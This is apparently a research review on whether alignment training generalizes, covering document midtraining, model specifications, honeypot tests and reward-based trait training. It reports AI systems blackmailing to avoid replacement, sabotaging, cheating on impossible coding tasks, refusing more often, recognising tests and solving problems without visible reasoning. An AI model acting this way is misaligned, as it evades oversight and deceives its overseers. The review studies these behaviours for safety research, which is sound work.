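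They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow one of the two rules. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments. The table shows how often the model then followed the rule from its documents when the two rules conflicted.

| Rule in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Followed the documents' rule |
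|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2 percent choose the cheapest crew against the charter | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Cheapest crew | 2 percent follow the charter against price | 46% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which rule the model learned. This is stronger evidence than the cheese experiment that developers can steer a model in this way. The effect seems to depend on model size, however. In Gemma 3 12B, documents about the charter raised charter-following from 22 to 65 percent. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the rate was 12 percent with the documents and 9 percent without them.

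The effect was also fragile. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples was enough to make the charter-trained model prefer the cheapest crew. The toy model with texture and colour suggests why. Suppose the grocer's staff mislabel a few ripe green tomatoes as unripe. To fit the ordinary photographs of ripe tomatoes and these mistakes, the network needs

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 1 and w₁g₁ − w₂g₂ = −1

Adding the two equations gives w₁g₁ = 0, so a network that fits both must ignore texture completely, however large g₁ is. Similarly, Caruana's auxiliary task had no effect once the target task led to only one solution. But a large network can memorise exceptions or fit them imperfectly, which may be why GLM-4.5-Air still followed the charter 13 percent of the time.

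Counterexamples that favour the intended rule should benefit from the documents instead of competing with them. The results for the smallest Gemma model weakly support this. It followed the charter 12 percent of the time with the documents alone, 11 percent with 2 percent correct counterexamples alone, and 26 percent with both. These figures come from single runs, but they fit the earlier evidence that a few counterexamples and a good auxiliary task can work together.

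After fine-tuning with the 164 conflicting examples, GLM-4.5-Air answered questions about the charter as accurately as before and endorsed it about as often, but it no longer followed it, especially when doing so required a sacrifice. A developer would have missed the problem by asking the model about its values.

### From simple chats to agents

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a safety problem. In the test scenarios, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the emails that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger.

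The specification for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that good ends justify bad means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were short conversations, each with one question and one answer. The test was very different. The model had to use tools and read long documents, and behaving well required it to accept its own replacement.

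The comparison method, based on the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, fine-tunes a model on good answers together with written reasoning about the specification. The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

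Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these rates. The documents also reduced the need to train on written reasoning. Models trained on the documents and then on answers without reasoning did better than models trained only on answers with reasoning. This could be useful because developers monitor a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and training directly on that reasoning might make it less informative.

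Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results. With the combined method, they measured 3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3. The improvement for Qwen2.5 is therefore large and reproducible, but for Qwen3 the combined method was only about three points better than fine-tuning with reasoning in the retest.

These results show better behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, but they are less direct evidence about steering than the cheese experiment. Li and colleagues did not construct two rules that fit the fine-tuning chats equally well and then check which one the model learned. A model could avoid blackmail because it accepts being replaced, or because it has learned to be cautious whenever a situation looks like a safety test.

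### How much fine-tuning the documents replace

Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The documents helped at every size. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same performance, so 2,000 examples with the documents could roughly match 80,000 without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer examples without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These figures do not include the resources needed to make the documents and train on them.

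With enough training examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions came close to zero harmful actions, so the test could no longer show a difference. The documents may add little when developers have plenty of good training data with reasoning, but a harder test is needed to find out. This comparison used only one seed.

The documents partly protected the models against bad fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues replaced 2 percent of the examples for Qwen2.5 with responses that violated the specification. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 percent with the documents, but reached 65 percent without them. With 20 percent bad examples, the rate with the documents was 67 percent, about the same as in the starting model. Qwen3 got worse more gradually and returned to its starting rate only when 80 percent of the examples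 were bad.

Li and colleagues' paper reported greater resistance to bad examples. But in that experiment, Qwen2.5 already took harmful actions about half the time before any bad examples were added, so it had less room to get worse.

### Rules, reasons and worked examples

Some developers prefer to give models explicit rules, while others try to teach values and judgment that a model can apply to new cases. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only those rules, the second added the values and reasons behind them, and the third instead added many more detailed rules to match the second in length. They generated the same amount of training data from each.

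Adding either reasons or detailed rules reduced harmful actions. Reasons were better than detailed rules at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. The table shows how often models did this.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A model that understands a principle should also follow it in cases that its fine-tuning examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this with the trading charter. Their documents described all seven clauses that could decide an assignment, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, the documents raised charter-following from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Both models fully learned the five demonstrated clauses with or without the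 documents.

In another setting, the team taught models an invented version of Python. The documents described eight unusual coding rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. The models used the other four less often as fine-tuning went on, which shows that fine-tuning on part of a specification can make a model follow the rest less.

Much of the documents' effect also seems to come from worked examples rather than explanations. About half of the charter documents showed how a clerk would decide a specific case. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions, charter-following in Gemma 3 12B fell from 65 to 37 percent, compared with 22 percent without any charter documents. General descriptions produced about a third of the original gain. This is a problem if developers hope to use documents for behaviour they cannot demonstrate.

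Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They show that adding reasons to a set of rules helps, but they don't show that reasons are enough without examples.

### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Documents can also describe how AI systems in general behave, without specifying how a particular model should behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models learn what to expect of an AI assistant from such text and then act accordingly. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with synthetic documents making up about 1 percent of the training text. The documents, which included research papers, news articles and film summaries, described an AI choosing between a good action and a tempting bad one and explained why it rejected the alternative.

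The test questions involved similar choices. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The team generated training documents from 2,671 of these questions and held back another 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Questions used to make documents | Held-back questions |
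|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect also persisted after conventional fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned stories chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

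Surprisingly, after the same fine-tuning, the model trained on the misaligned stories also did better than the ordinary model, though not as well as the one trained on aligned stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

The evidence has other limits. Every question, including the held-back ones, was a choice between two written actions. The models were too weak for realistic tests as agents and had no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In a separate experiment, the aligned stories did not prevent emergent misalignment.

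### OpenAI's test on a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that used these stories with a much stronger model. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 stories about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of stories about misaligned AI. The third version skipped this stage.

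All three then went through reasoning training, which combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the effect of the stories.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the version with aligned stories did best and the one with misaligned stories did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

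Seven other tests used more varied conversations, including a blackmail scenario, difficult questions about human well-being, and prompts based on real ChatGPT conversations that tended to bring out deception. The aligned and misaligned stories led to similar scores on five of the seven. The aligned stories led to better behaviour on the blackmail test, but the misaligned stories led to better scores on the questions about well-being. Both versions scored at least as well as the one without stories on every test.

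The differences also disappeared when the models were tested as agents. Some tests measured whether a model would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose, and others used impossible coding problems, which a model could pass only by cheating. Average scores for the three versions did not differ significantly, though the version with aligned stories did best on some tests and worst on another.

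If the aligned stories had given the model better values, they should have helped more than the misaligned ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may instead have made the model more aware of alignment problems, which helped it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. That would resemble what Tice and colleagues saw after fine-tuning their models. Alternatively, the stories may have made the model better at recognising tests. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

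### Teaching traits to Gemini

In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported more encouraging results with Gemini 3 Flash. They adapted Li and colleagues' method, starting from a document describing desirable traits. They generated forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about a world in which Gemini had these traits, and then chats in which it displayed them.

The chats were single exchanges in which users asked for difficult advice. The tests covered quite different situations:

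- A simulated therapy client tried to get the model to confirm delusions.
- An agent under pressure to perform well could break its constraints.
- An agent faced a threat to its autonomy, as in the email scenarios.
- Another model spent five turns trying to provoke behaviour that went against the traits.

Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four tests. The documents were less dependable, but they improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chats. General ability stayed about the same. These results support the idea that documents and demonstrations can work together in a large commercial model.

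Getting the documents to work took many weeks, and early attempts severely damaged the model's abilities. The team had more success when they started from a pretrained model instead of one already trained as an assistant. Early versions of the model could also list the desired traits without displaying them in conversation, much as GLM-4.5-Air endorsed a charter that it no longer followed.

The team found that auxiliary data can be ambiguous too. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they used training examples that all contained unclear requests. The examples also fitted the simpler rule of always asking, and the model learned that instead. It even asked for clarification when a user wanted to know what 1 + 1 was. Mixing in ordinary chats helped with such problems.

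To find other unintended patterns, the researchers had a language model look for features that recurred across batches of examples. They found, for instance, that many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing those answers from the data reduced the share of responses that opened this way from 26 to 20 percent. It did not change how often the model confirmed delusions, although the team had suspected that the two were connected.

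### Why the results differ

The positive and negative results come from quite different experiments:

| | Li and colleagues (agents) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the documents | A specification for the model, with reasons | Fictional AI systems making good or bad choices | Gemini displaying desirable traits |
| Training afterwards | Chats demonstrating the specified behaviour | Reasoning tasks without safety training | Chats demonstrating the traits |
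| Results in unfamiliar settings | Large improvement | No consistent benefit from aligned stories | Improvement on most tests |

The most important difference is probably that OpenAI's models never trained on demonstrations of the behaviour that the stories described. This makes the experiment most similar to the documents-only control of Li and colleagues, which also did much worse than documents and demonstrations together. OpenAI's result is therefore evidence that such stories are not enough by themselves, but it is little evidence about whether they would help a model learn more from good demonstrations.

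Later training on unrelated subjects can also weaken what a model learned from documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked good AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent after training on question-and-answer examples. This lead disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The lead is also hard to interpret because the documents provided about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the question-and-answer data.

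Reinforcement learning may be particularly good at removing the effect of such documents. Baines and colleagues trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on documents about the trading charter and then on ambiguous assignments. The documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the second stage was fine-tuning on example answers, but by only 8 points when it was reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments. When they let the model reason first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and still chose the cheapest crew.

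But reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* found that documents could still limit the spread of bad behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues note that benefits from Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

The content of the documents may also matter. Li and colleagues described the model by name and explained a specification for it, while OpenAI's stories were about various fictional AI systems. A model might apply a description of itself more readily than a story about another AI. Giving reasons is less likely to explain a difference in results, since the stories also explained the AI's choices.

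The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference either. OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues did in their experiments with agents, though a stronger model might need more. Other training settings could matter. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, documents reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers in a 120-billion-parameter model from 41 to 17 percent, but the method did not work reliably in 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family. A single success or failure may therefore depend more on the settings than on the method.

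The experiments differ in too many ways to settle which explanation is right. Researchers could test Li and colleagues' documents and Tice and colleagues' stories with OpenAI's reasoning training, both with and without demonstrations of the specified behaviour. They would also need to test whether documents can determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit the same training data, which neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind did. The cheese and shipping experiments tested this, but only with open models and rules much simpler than honesty or accepting replacement.

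## Good behaviour trained in one setting and tested in others

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they rely on good behaviour carrying over from the situations they do cover. In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour learned from a narrow dataset spreads to other settings, perhaps because training brings out a malicious persona. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published experiments on whether good behaviour can spread too.

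### Training on scenarios like the test

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this failure to compare training methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models with honeypots, which are scenarios designed to give a model a chance to misbehave. Many of their results are averages over three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

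When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its data on good behaviour came from chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore fell back on pretraining when working as agents, and treated the test as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation, but it also misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

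The team first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios very similar to the test. Each scenario gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and in every transcript the assistant resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

They then generated new responses with a system prompt that told the model, for example, to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this prompt before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both datasets, but in the new one it more often explained its ethical reasons. Misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent with the best version of the prompt, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

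Keeping a bad system prompt in the training data could also help. Putting a prompt calling for ruthlessness before good responses reduced misbehaviour further. Inoculation prompting does the opposite, putting such an instruction before bad responses.

### Advice to people facing dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user, not the model, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. Usually, breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help the user reach a reasonable goal. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act more freely without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant suggests ways to respond faster but declines to pick a new limit, and says the grid's operators and managers should decide.

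| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions with ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 of the tokens. Although the data contained only conversations, training on it changed how the model acted when it had tools and a goal of its own.

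Rewriting the answers mattered much more than revising the questions. To make the dataset, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Misbehaviour was 2 percent when the team skipped revising the questions, within the margin of error, but 19 percent when they skipped rewriting the answers, almost as high as with no added data. A developer who collected good ethical questions and used a model's first answers could easily conclude that the approach had failed.

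### Why the test-like data did not help elsewhere

Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, although the team used an older version of the audit.

The test-like data probably failed here because they were ambiguous. A model could fit them by learning to act ethically, or by learning to resist temptation only in scenarios with this particular structure. Both rules give a low score on the honeypots, but only the first should improve behaviour in the audit. The advice data cannot teach the second rule, because they contain no scenarios in which the assistant itself is tempted. A model could still fit the advice data by learning only to give users ethical advice, but that would not have improved its behaviour as an agent.

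Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation, since they did not check which rule each model had learned. They do say that training on the test can fix a symptom without fixing the underlying problem, and that it makes the test less useful for detecting misalignment. As further evidence, they point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

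Training aimed at particular tests sometimes generalizes better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that raised a model's scores on publicly available safety tests. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Each method had to improve scores on several tests at once, so a rule that worked for only one format may have been less likely to succeed.

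### The constitution and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, much as in model spec midtraining, and then fine-tuned them on general chats. With a large set of documents and stories about well-behaved AI, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they are not comparable with the 22 percent above. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens of data.

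None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. One set of about 12,000 showed characters with good mental health, who could set boundaries or stay calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team does not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

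Models learned the constitution better from documents than from chats. The team turned each document into a question and answer with almost the same content and trained separate models on these chats. The models trained on documents recalled more facts about the constitution and invented fewer, although the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts might instead train a model to treat the assistant as someone who makes things up.

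Even so, the models did not fully apply the constitution to themselves. They answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks. The gap remained in Opus 4.5, and adding good examples to the fine-tuning data did not close it.

### Unused tools and reinforcement learning

A small change to reinforcement learning also helped. In the original training tasks, a user made a harmful request in an ordinary chat. The team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts but left the user's request unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its honeypot scores improved faster. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in its introduction and the improvement small but significant in its results section. Because the system prompts also changed, the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

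To test whether the benefits of the documents would last, the team applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had trained only on general examples. The other three had trained on the constitution documents and then, respectively, on general examples, examples of harmless behaviour, and questions about the model's values. The versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout the reinforcement learning.

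This was a fairly easy test of persistence, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Long training on coding or mathematics could weaken the benefits, as reinforcement learning did with the trading charter. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking if a training task encouraged it.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI's experiment used reinforcement learning from the start. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes fifteen traits the researchers wanted a model to have, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). A language model then wrote conversations that tested these traits in twelve areas, such as health, law and engineering.

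Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a user has 50 minutes to make the lights on a fleet of warehouse robots look brighter for a VIP visit. Doing this would require new firmware. The criteria favour a safer workaround, or updating a few robots with a way to undo the change.

The team replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. A baseline model had the same starting point and the same amount of compute but received only the usual data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were separate from the training data, and the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

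This improvement depended on rewarding the traits, which improved the model on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, the model did not significantly improve on any of the ten. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they skipped rewriting the answers. In both studies, models apparently learned good behaviour from the standard the answers had to meet, and little from seeing difficult questions.

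### Training on health alone

Conversations in twelve areas could overlap with the evaluations. To reduce this problem, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model in which the special 5 percent contained only conversations about health, then tested it on other subjects. Higher scores are better in this table.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
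| Not being deceptive in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the health-trained model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The team also trained a model without any conversations about health and science. It improved on health evaluations about as much as the model trained on all twelve areas.

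These results are the best evidence in either study on whether good behaviour spreads between subjects. If a model had learned only to be careful about medicine, we would not expect it to stop cheating on coding tasks. The coding result depends on the measure, though. In a separate analysis of whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour, the model trained on all areas and the baseline cheated about equally often on impossible coding tasks.

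The significance tests account for variation between test examples but not between repeated training runs, and the random seed can affect results a great deal. The trait-trained model also gained 7.1 points on a software engineering test, which is hard to explain by training on conversations about fairness and honesty. It may have solved more problems because it cheated less, or the two runs may have differed by chance. But three models trained with different selections of the trait data all improved, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result.

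### Resistance to harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to make the models behave badly. In one test, they used a system prompt to request inaccurate and unhelpful medical guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance improved both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not become less responsive to prompts in general.

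The team also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model without the reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (general health questions) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
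| Following OpenAI's specification for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects. Developers who have to train on flawed data would want this combination.

However, this comparison used a model that had received no reinforcement learning, rather than the equal-compute baseline, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary. The prompt experiment used the equal-compute baseline, so it is stronger evidence that the trait data helped.

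### More refusals

A model can look better behaved by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused or partly refused 23.9 percent of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. In everyday chats, the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

To check whether refusals explained the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those evaluations measured the trained traits directly, and without them the average improvement falls to about 0.06. The gains on deceptive reasoning and on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, almost disappear.

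Leaving out refusals may also hide real improvements, since refusing is sometimes the right response. Refusals appear to account for some of the gains, but not for the large ones on cheating and health.

### Models may recognise tests

A model could also do well because it knows it is being tested. For example, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing tests fell to zero, but according to the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had realised when it was being tested.

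*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic examined this before the model's release by adjusting its internal activity to make it less aware of tests. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the team looked for features that had become more active during alignment training and found that many represented fake, suspicious or fictional content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model's results moved towards those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

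A model trained on artificial dilemmas can learn the proxy rule of behaving well whenever a situation looks artificial. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like its honeypots, which may have encouraged this. But *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) notes that Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had not trained it on those scenarios and had removed other data that encouraged such remarks.

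Kutasov and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The models could not have seen that particular test in pretraining, but they could still have recognised it as artificial.

Jagadeesh and colleagues used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products in 16 of their 53 evaluations, which should make those 16 look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average improvement across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Test recognition could explain part of that difference, but so could the subjects of the evaluations or how much room the baseline had to improve. The results from real conversations suggest that some of the benefit is real and that the overall average may overstate it.

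Checking whether a model suspects it is being tested will become harder if models stop mentioning their suspicions. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could recognise a test without showing any sign of it in its text.

### Do alignment tests measure the same thing?

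Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that a few broad traits influence behaviour on many tests. If so, models that do well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. They checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

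The average correlation between tests was 0.107, and adjusting for each model's capability lowered it to 0.063. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly. These results count against the idea that alignment is a single quality that training can increase.

Jagadeesh and colleagues reply that the correlations are weak but higher than chance. When they shuffled the scores at random, the average correlation nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029. Some individual correlations were strong, such as 0.84 between the score for beneficial traits and a test of deception.

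The training experiments are more informative here than the correlations, because released models differ in many ways at once, and those differences could hide a shared influence. In the experiments, changing one part of the training improved results on most evaluations. Still, the weak correlations are a good reason to test each important behaviour separately, since a model that has become more honest may not have become less likely to cheat.

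### Developers testing their own methods

Both studies come from companies that sell the kind of model they tested. These companies have an interest in showing that their training works, and they chose which experiments to run and report. Many of the evaluations are internal, which makes the results harder for others to check.

There are still some reasons to trust the findings. OpenAI's evaluations included many public tests from other researchers, and both teams reported results that weaken their case, such as the increase in refusals. The two companies also reached similar conclusions using different methods. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they did not document, so success at two companies does not establish that another developer could repeat it.

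Neither company has solved the problem in practice. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5. Yet in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also listed recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

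This is compatible with the results from May, because a method can reduce misbehaviour on several tests and still leave many situations in which the model behaves badly. But Lindsey's statement suggests that developers should treat the successful datasets as exceptions that took searching to find. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions before they found the advice data.

### The argument for broader training data

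Developers can respond to poor generalization by making alignment data more varied. They can add new kinds of decisions, including rare and important ones such as whether to evade human control, and vary details that should not matter, such as conversation length or the available tools. A model trained on good behaviour in many contexts is less likely to associate it with any one of them. If a small share of varied data is enough, this would also add little to the cost of training.

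The unused tools are an example of the second kind of variety. OpenAI's results are less clear on how much variety a developer needs. The health conversations worked well even though they covered only one subject, so the range of subjects may matter less than the range of traits or the quality of the reward.

Critics of this approach point out that nobody knows which kinds of variety matter. Conversations can differ in so many ways that developers cannot cover every combination. Unusual, high-stakes scenarios are also hard to make realistic, and adding more of them could teach a model to recognise tests, as may have happened with Sonnet 4.5.

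A deeper objection is that better generalization of abilities gives little reason to expect better generalization of values. If a model learns a faulty method of calculation, it can detect that its answers are wrong and correct the method. Feedback from the world does not correct values in this way, so a model that has learned to please people instead of helping them will not discover a mistake by getting better at pleasing them.

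More varied data also cannot remove a proxy that fits every training setting. If the people or models that grade responses slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, more conversations with the same graders will reinforce agreeableness in more situations. In the grocer's case, photographs from ten warehouses would help if each had its own lighting, but not if every ripe tomato were red. Broader data can help a model ignore irrelevant context, but a consistent flaw in the answers or rewards needs a different remedy.

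### Which rule did the models learn?

Both studies tested models far from their training data, and the results rule out some narrow proxies. The advice-trained model had learned more than to give good advice, and the health-trained model had learned more than to be careful about health. The new settings worked as separating tests for these proxies, although neither team designed them that way.

A model could do well on most of these tests because it cares about the people involved, but many broader proxies could still explain the same results, such as avoiding anything risky, deferring to whoever is in charge, or writing the kind of answer that graders like. Neither team named one of these proxies in advance and built a test to distinguish it from caring about the people involved. The comparison between test-like data and advice comes closest, but the audit measured many kinds of misbehaviour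 at once.

The distinction matters most where developers cannot check a model's behaviour. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models need to behave well for the right reasons, and not only in situations that people can check. For example, a model that defers to whoever is in charge would pass a test with honest managers but fail one in which its managers ask it to hide a crime.

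Researchers could use this difference to test the advice data. They could fine-tune two copies of a model on workplace tasks in which following the manager is always ethical, adding the advice data for only one copy, and then give both copies managers who ask for something wrong. If only the copy trained with the advice data refused, this would show that the data had steered it away from a known proxy.

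## How the order of training stages affects the learned goal

A developer with good auxiliary data, such as ethical advice, must still decide whether to train on it before, alongside or after the target task. The order can change which goal a model learns. The most systematic evidence comes from Brown and Young, whose small agents learned one or two goals in sequence.

### Coloured shapes in mazes

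Each agent moved through 8-by-8 mazes, which it saw as images. In the simplest version, a maze contained a single object, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Going for red objects and going for crosses earned the same reward, so these mazes are ambiguous data.

The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. Brown and Young also trained 190 agents whose mazes included a distractor, an object that brought no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

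To test an agent, the researchers placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 attempts. They added a colour and two shapes that no goal had used, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, might have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, which tests whether it favours colour or shape.

Nothing in the training required an agent's choices between such pairs to be consistent. To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and assumed that

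probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With a lead of 1, the agent chooses A 73 percent of the time, and with a lead of 2, 88 percent. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents therefore behaved as if they had a fairly stable ranking of objects, most of which they had never trained on.

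### What the agents preferred

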